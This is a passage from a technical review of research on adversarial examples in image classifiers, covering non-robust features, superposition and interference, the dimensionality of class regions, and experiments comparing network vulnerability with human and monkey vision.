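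Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It made bugs rarer but did not make the features more robust, so the two weaknesses respond to different remedies. The average L2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

The score measures transfer between networks with the same design and training data, so a flaw they all share would look like a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues checked the low end of the scale by training networks on relabelled examples built not to transfer. Accuracy was 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with the next class, so the networks learned almost nothing useful from them. No similar check shows that every high-scoring example contains a useful feature.

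They also offer a different explanation for the robust set's disappointing results. Their network trained on such a set kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, yet fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.1. Fragile features had apparently returned. A robust feature such as a shape may consist of many small fragile patterns, and ordinary training doesn't stop a network from using those patterns individually.

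### Features that other training methods ignore

A pattern that predicts labels may be of little use for anything else. Li and colleagues tested how useful non-robust features are to three training methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning gives two altered versions of a picture similar embeddings, masked modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. They trained networks by each method on robust and non-robust datasets built from classifiers trained with labels. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network was trained on the original pictures.

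On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the non-robust set had a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, not real features of the images.

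This finding conflicts less with the relabelling experiment than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues claimed, correctly, that the patterns predict labels on new pictures. A method that never sees labels is less likely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The finding does rule out the stronger idea that any good learner would pick up these patterns.

Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different model designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Transfer between training methods is still possible. An attack designed to transfer has misled commercial multimodal models with perturbations made on ResNet-50.

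### Changes that stay realistic

Most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything, so realistic pictures occupy only a thin region of the space of possible images. Researchers call this region the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial examples stay on it.

Researchers built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Each picture shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program. An ordinary attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An on-manifold attack could change only the settings for position, shear, size and rotation, so its result was always another realistic letter.

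Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold of realistic pictures almost at right angles, and the nearest picture on the manifold was nearly always the original. However, the search for the nearest picture kept the font and letter fixed, so a change towards another letter would also have counted as leaving the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. This is expected, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic picture that the network gets wrong. Training on such examples reduced the test error, especially when there were few training pictures. But the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed as the test error fell. The results were similar for handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where a learned image generator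 approximated the true manifold.

They conclude that robustness to ordinary attacks is largely independent of generalisation when only the amount of training data varies. They reached the same conclusion when they measured the average size of the change an attack needed. This second measure is useful because a budget of 0.3 is large, and if nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate may not reveal modest differences between networks.

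An unrealistic change can still contain a useful feature. A picture of a cat with a faint trace of dog fur is unlike any real photograph, but the fur predicts "dog". Nakkiran similarly describes the direction of a PGD step as partly a feature and partly a random component that moves the image off the manifold of real images. We therefore can't tell from the distance to the manifold whether a new network would learn anything from a change.

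### Better performance from adversarial examples

If training on adversarial examples removes useful features, it should reduce accuracy on the task at hand, and it usually does. Its effect on other tasks can be the opposite. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 other classification tasks. (Transfer here means reusing a trained network, not reusing an adversarial example.)

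One test kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its last hidden layer. The robust networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12 tasks, with 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% against 38.5% on types of aircraft. When the whole network was retrained for each task, the robust networks matched or beat the ordinary ones, but by smaller margins. For one network design, adversarial training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy, after retraining, from 96.1% to 97.3%.

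The best amount of robustness varied by task. An L2 perturbation limit of 3 during training worked best for CIFAR-10 and a limit of 1 for CIFAR-100, while limits about a tenth as large worked best for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that tasks with finer visual detail need features that strong adversarial training suppresses. When they shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the differences between tasks mostly disappeared, which fits that explanation.

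These results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that robust features are more widely useful than fragile ones. Fragile features help a network on the dataset it learned from but may help much less elsewhere.

Training on adversarial examples can raise accuracy on the original task. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that mixing clean and adversarial pictures disrupts batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's numbers by their mean and variance over the current batch. Their method, AdvProp, normalises the two kinds of picture separately and shares all the other weights. The finished network keeps only the normalisation for clean pictures.

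With attacks of up to 4/255, AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. The separate normalisation mattered most in weaker networks. On ResNet-50, mixing clean and adversarial pictures without it reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The method greatly increases the computation needed for training, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tries to reduce.

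AdvProp shows that training on adversarial examples need not reduce clean accuracy, even without extra images. Xie and colleagues tested the trained networks on clean, corrupted and restyled images but not against PGD, so their results do not show that one network can be both highly accurate and adversarially robust.

### Three positions on generalisation

One position is that networks generalise partly by using patterns that attackers can reverse, so generalisation and fragility share a cause. It predicts that a new network should learn something true from adversarial changes, that these changes should transfer between networks, and that a network which stops using the fragile patterns should lose clean accuracy. All three predictions hold for standard attacks on ordinary classifiers. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, still starts from this position. But the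 position cannot explain Nakkiran's non-transferring examples or his black and white pictures, and AdvProp is evidence against any version in which learning from adversarial examples must reduce accuracy.

A second position is that fragility has a separate cause, faults that contribute nothing to accuracy. Better generalisation should then leave robustness unchanged, as Stutz and colleagues found, and repairing the faults should not reduce accuracy. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues found at small budgets fit this view. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence against it as a general explanation, because changes that exploited only useless faults could not have taught a new network to classify 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, the overlap of features inside the network. Researchers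 can test this by measuring a network's internal workings.

The remaining position is that accuracy and robustness conflict only when data are limited, as in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. If so, adversarially trained networks should catch up in clean accuracy as the training set grows. On the artificial letters, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many pictures to match the accuracy of ordinary training. That is encouraging, but an ordinary network would also improve with the extra pictures, so the gap closes only if ordinary training has little left to gain.

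Ilyas and colleagues think the need for more data follows from their account, since a network that ignores fragile features learns less from each picture. They doubt that a shortage of data alone explains adversarial examples, because errors due to chance patterns in a small training set would not help a new network classify new pictures. They also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. More data would not change that result, though adversarial training would. Consistent with this, Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on 40,000 letters were about as easy to attack as those trained on 250.

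## Measurements inside networks

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to features that share directions inside the network, so an attacker who changes one feature also changes others. Other researchers point to the enormous variety of images that a network confidently assigns to each class.

### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space, and the feature's strength as the distance along that direction. A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because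 most features are absent from most inputs, and absent features don't interfere with the ones that are present.

If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

The sum is called interference, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a small example in which three features share two dimensions: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). Feature 3 overlaps with feature 1 by 0.71 and with feature 2 by −0.71. Suppose that the network has to name the strongest feature and that the strengths are 0.8, 1 and 0. An attacker then makes a change with an L2 size of 0.12:

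| Feature | True strength, before | True strength, after | Network's reading, before | Network's reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

Feature 2 is still the strongest, but the network now outputs feature 1, because adding a little of feature 3 raised the reading of feature 1 by 0.06 and lowered that of feature 2 by the same amount. If the network had a third dimension, the features would not interfere with each other. Switching the output would then take a change of more than 0.14, which would make feature 1 actually the strongest, so this network would have no adversarial examples.

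The attack depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of dimensions. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), feature 3 would raise both readings equally and be useless for this attack.

### From toy networks to image models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than the layer had dimensions, and learned thresholds that cut off small amounts of interference between them. An attacker can get past such a threshold by adding up many small effects. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.25 to the target's reading, even if the target is absent. Elhage and colleagues showed that such attacks work on their toy networks, and suggested that interference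 might also explain adversarial examples in real ones.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and a 20-dimensional layer. The features were always present for some networks and present as little as a tenth of the time for others. Networks with rarer features stored more of them and were damaged more by attacks, except for a dip in vulnerability when networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with rare features look more robust, not less. Training the toy networks on adversarial examples made them more robust and reduced the number of features they stored.

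Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in a real image model, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in one. They compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from a fixed number of directions. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct.

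In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features were active for ordinary pictures, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after PGD. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, although a count alone cannot show that those features caused the error.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which attack interference should favour. Their toy networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions and had to name the class with the most evidence. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the true class and the target class, the most effective change of a given L2 size points along

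Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

PGD does not use this formula, yet it found nearly the same direction. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When the number of dimensions was fixed at 5, robust accuracy fell from 92% with 5 classes to 33.5% with 20.

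The researchers then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10 and three other sets of photographs. When PGD made one network label a truck as a car, it also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. Across many attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes shared 2 dimensions, and 0.16 when they had 10. Without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, when stronger regularisation reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

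But the overlap did not determine whether attacks succeeded. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but the network remained almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that narrow layers do not cause fragility merely by weakening the network, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did fall along with clean accuracy. The figures also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main cause of these networks' fragility. Overlap between features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but nobody has labels for those features.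 Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Shared interference and transfer

Superposition offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together leaves those overlaps unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement of features therefore have the same weak points, even if their individual activations look nothing alike.

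Stevinson and colleagues found that the training data can fix the arrangement, because networks tend to place features that often occur together so that they interfere little. They trained toy networks from different random starting weights on data with three kinds of correlation:

| Features in the training data | Transfer between networks |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 33% |
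| Correlated with their neighbours around a ring | 98% |

The superposition account adds a mechanism to Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. On this account, a feature becomes fragile if its direction overlaps with others that affect the answer, rather than being fragile in itself. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the attack adds combinations of features that are useful on ordinary pictures.

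The transfer rates come from toy networks. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy approached 100% and the arrangement of classes varied randomly between runs. If transfer depended mainly on that arrangement, adversarial examples should transfer poorly between these more accurate networks.

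### Neurons with one main job

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons, the individual units in a layer, that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind several of the classic examples, with a better design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but at least 99% were in the new version.

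Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but contributes the word "John" for both.

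These findings weaken the case that real networks pack unrelated features together as toy networks do. The InceptionV1 result matters most because InceptionV1 is an image classifier and because better design, with no extra neurons, removed most of the apparent mixing. If the same holds for other image models, the toy results may apply to them less than Gorton and Lewis hoped. Lewis also co-authored *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

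However, they do not rule out interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one possible explanation for the observation that a neuron responds to several concepts. Features can also overlap outside the neurons. In a transformer, every layer's neurons add their output to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that later layers read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. For example, Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions cannot all be at right angles.

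A neuron with a clear role on ordinary inputs can still be vulnerable to attack. It may respond only to dogs in natural photographs, yet respond to a cat after PGD has altered the image. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the number of features active together grows with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest, but about twenty times as many in total.

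### The images a network accepts

Fort had already explained attacks on language models by comparing the dimensions of the input with those of the output. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply a related idea to the set of images that a network assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For class c, it contains every image x in the cube [0, 1]ᴰ for which

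p(c | x) > 0.9,

where D is the number of input values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives the class.

To draw a sample from the set, the researchers start from an image of random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises log p(c | x), clip any value that leaves the range, and stop once p(c | x) passes 0.9. The procedure resembles targeted PGD but has no perturbation budget. They collected up to a million samples per class.

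They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main axes, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the variance is equal in all D directions, the participation ratio is D. If only two directions vary, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is (9 + 1)²/(9² + 1²) = 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has 90% of the variance.

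| Network | Input values | Ratio, network's images | Ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

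A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones and 20 to 24 for natural images. It underestimates large values because sampling a high-dimensional set densely enough would take an impossible number of images.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On their account, a network's "cat" region fills so much of image space that every picture, even one of a dog, lies close to it. If so, robustness would require class regions of much lower dimension. Training might reduce that dimension because it depends on the network, whereas Shafahi and colleagues' proof concerns the dimension of the input, which no training method can change.

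The account predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions, which lie farther from a typical image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy, although none had been trained to reduce the dimension. The average squared distance from random noise to a class region was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, the average squared distance between two images of random noise is 512. The same trends appeared among robust ImageNet networks.

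In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples looked like noise, and the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples were recognisable for the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which were deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140).

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so in place of a class the researchers used the set of all images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with such captions, and noise about 0.25. A caption of random letters gave the same result as real captions, and the samples again looked like noise. The high dimension therefore reflects how CLIP's image encoder responds to pixels and depends little on the caption's meaning.

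### A formula for the distance

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance with a simplified class region, an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and has its centre at a random point in the cube. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Within the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term counts any part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface.

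In their example, D is 3,072 and the radii range from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19:

| Dimensions of the region (d) | First term | Radial term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 510 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The last figure is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance to an ellipsoid that extends in every dimension was about 50.

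Even a squared distance of 13 is well above the limit for an ordinary attack, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared length of only 3. The formula explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but it does not predict that standard networks are fragile at the usual attack size. It also implies that reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 would increase the squared distance by less than a tenth. This fits poorly with the claim that networks must come close to the dimension of natural images, because the most robust networks already have regions of about 250 dimensions and still make many errors under attack.

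### Whether dimension explains fragility

The evidence from trained networks is correlational. Adversarial training could make networks robust and also reduce the dimension of their class regions without one causing the other. To test whether lower dimension causes robustness, researchers would have to reduce the dimension directly and then attack the network.

A more serious doubt is that the standard network's participation ratio of about 3,060 may mostly reflect how small a change is enough to fool it. A fragile network needs only a tiny change before it confidently assigns a noise image to any class, so its samples are almost the same noise images the procedure started from. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so a million samples drawn without any network would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, which is nearly identical to the standard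 network's.

Salvatore and colleagues' own measurements support this reading. The standard network's samples have a variance of about 0.1 in every direction, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12 (0.083), and contain as much fine detail as white noise. Like natural images, samples from robust networks vary more in some directions than in others and contain less fine detail, so something other than distance has changed in those networks. But even the main directions in which these samples vary match those of natural images hardly better than chance.

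A control experiment measured the distance from natural images to the "truck" region to check whether noise was a fair starting point. Across networks, these distances closely tracked the distances from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it does not settle the question about dimension. Samples that started from photographs would probably give a fragile network a participation ratio close to 10, because they would hardly differ from the photographs.

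Strictly speaking, every network's class regions have the full 3,072 dimensions. If the probability changes smoothly and is above 0.9 at some image, it is also above 0.9 at all images close enough to it. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples are spread, so it depends on how the researchers collect them. Their procedure varied somewhat between networks, since some of the more robust ones needed momentum or added noise. The search also failed for one class in each of two networks. The researchers left out networks that hide their gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

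The 0.9 threshold is also in effect stricter for robust networks, which typically give the right class 60% to 70% confidence on ordinary pictures, while standard networks often give it at least 95%. The "dog" region of a robust network therefore excludes many real photographs of dogs that the network classifies correctly. The stricter threshold makes the region smaller and harder to reach, which could account for part of the difference.

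The comparison with people is also uneven, because people recognise more than natural photographs. They can still recognise a cat with some noise added, in odd colours or as a drawing. Noise alone would not close the gap in the participation ratio, though. If natural pictures had a ratio of 10, adding noise with the same total variance would raise it only to about 40. The measure based on neighbouring samples would rise much more, since it responds to small variations in every direction. The true human figure and the dimension a network would have to match are therefore unknown.

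A robust classifier can have very high-dimensional class regions. For example, a classifier that separates Nakkiran's black and white pictures by overall brightness alone assigns about half of all possible images to each class, and samples that started from noise would vary in nearly every direction. It is still very robust on those pictures, because they lie far from the boundary between the classes. Large class regions make a network fragile only if they also come close to the pictures it has to classify.

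## Comparisons with human and animal vision

Researchers usually cite people as proof that a recogniser can be both accurate and robust, because the changes that fool ordinary networks rarely alter what a person sees. But those changes were designed to fool networks, and since 2018 several teams have tried to design changes that affect people or monkeys.

### Viewers in a hurry

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer from networks to people. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once and added a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet photographs. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing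 patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so the control pictures carried the same perturbation upside down. Turning it upside down almost completely disabled the attack on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was marginal for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

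Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes they could choose from. For example, people might have to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after it had been altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the networks' answer more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

### Viewers with unlimited time

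Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one copy and towards "truck" in the other. In some blocks of trials participants had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck.

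Across all perturbation budgets, 389 people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a budget of 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time. A network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People gave different answers to different questions about the same two pictures, so they cannot simply have been choosing the sharper copy.

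These results show a slight bias in a forced choice. When participants saw a single altered picture and had to say what it was, they made few errors even at 16/255, so the pictures are adversarial examples for networks but not for people. The bias still supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations contain patterns related to the target class, since people respond to those patterns too.

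Studies can easily overstate how far people and networks agree on adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which label a network will give to an image designed to fool it, even one that resembles television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. Dujmović and colleagues think people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

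### Changes designed with robust networks

Adversarially trained networks are much better at predicting which image changes affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used them to alter photographs of animals, with changes limited to an L2 norm of at most 30. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of that size typically shifts each color value by about 20 out of 255, and is about a quarter of the distance between two ordinary ImageNet photographs. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories.

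At the full perturbation budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing does not explain the result.

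It is doubtful whether these pictures count as adversarial examples for people. If most viewers see a bird where there used to be a dog, the correct label has arguably changed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Tramèr and colleagues that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to paste a small picture of another object into the photograph. However, the robust networks found much more efficient changes than blending in a photograph from the target category, which had no effect at this budget.

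People needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did for the same level of disruption. That network differed from the one used to guide the attack only in its random starting weights. The attack was therefore better suited to the network than to people, and the true difference could be smaller than twofold.

### Neurons in monkeys

Guo and colleagues attacked neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. They repeated four steps over six days:

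1. They recorded how 21 sites in the cortex responded to ordinary and altered photographs.
2. They trained a network to predict those responses.
3. They ran PGD on the network to find the changes that should affect each site most.
4. They showed the newly altered photographs to the monkey the next day.

At an L2 budget of 1, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. This budget is smaller than the change made by turning one pixel from black to white. People who compared the altered photographs with the originals detected the difference with 51% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). With an average budget of 4, altering a photograph from a category that a site hardly responded to could make the site respond as strongly as it did to the category that normally excited it most.

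These figures are lower limits on the attack's possible effect on the monkey, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of its brain. The effect at the smallest perturbation budget grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to small groups of neural sites in three monkeys. Nearly invisible changes to a picture raised the activity of a chosen site while leaving its neighbours mostly unaffected. The effects were smaller than the model had predicted. The model also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, whereas ordinary networks have universal perturbations.

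Sensitive neurons don't necessarily cause an animal to make mistakes, because a judgment draws on many neurons and each of these attacks targeted one or a few. The monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so neither study shows whether they misidentified anything. Guo and colleagues leave open whether primate recognition is less robust than it seems or whether the brain corrects such errors, either across a population of neurons or at a later stage.

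Robust networks may not represent pictures as monkeys do, even when their single units are similarly sensitive. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkey visual cortex and found little similarity.

### Images that only a network recognises

Networks also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues measured this with model metamers, different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at some layer of a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations matched those of a natural picture. Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust training set in much the same way.

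A network's metamers are inputs that differ from a natural image or sound but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise them. In a test of ten standard image networks, participants sorted metamers into 16 categories. They did worse with each later layer and were close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers correctly. The result was the same for two speech networks and for image networks trained without labels.

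Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than natural pictures. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network.

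In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of them confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The low average is partly a result of the experiment's design. Two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the four rates had to average 50%. The main finding is that no classifier matched people better than the others.

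A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, and most of the pictures in this comparison lie outside that range.

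### The attack that people have never faced

Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, as a white-box attacker can through a network. Every experiment on people has therefore relied on transfer from networks, and the experiments on monkeys used fitted models. A researcher could in principle estimate a person's gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, one step of PGD would take 150,528 trials, or about 125 hours at three seconds each. It would actually take far longer because human answers vary, and telling a 52% preference from an even split takes about 2,400 trials.

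Attacks that don't use gradients are also hard to run on people. Square Attack queries a classifier up to 5,000 times about one picture and receives a score for every class each time. A person gives only one answer per viewing, by pressing a button, and over repeated viewings gets tired and remembers what the picture showed.

Transfer attacks can make a vulnerable system look immune. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on PGD examples made on another network at 8/255, and its accuracy fell only from 47.9% to 47.6%. Direct attacks do much more damage to such networks. AutoAttack at only 4/255 lowers the accuracy of one of Reznik and colleagues' robust classifiers, a ResNet-101, from 71.0% to 42.2%. If researchers could attack the ResNet-50 only through transfer, as they attack people,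 they might conclude that it had almost no adversarial examples.

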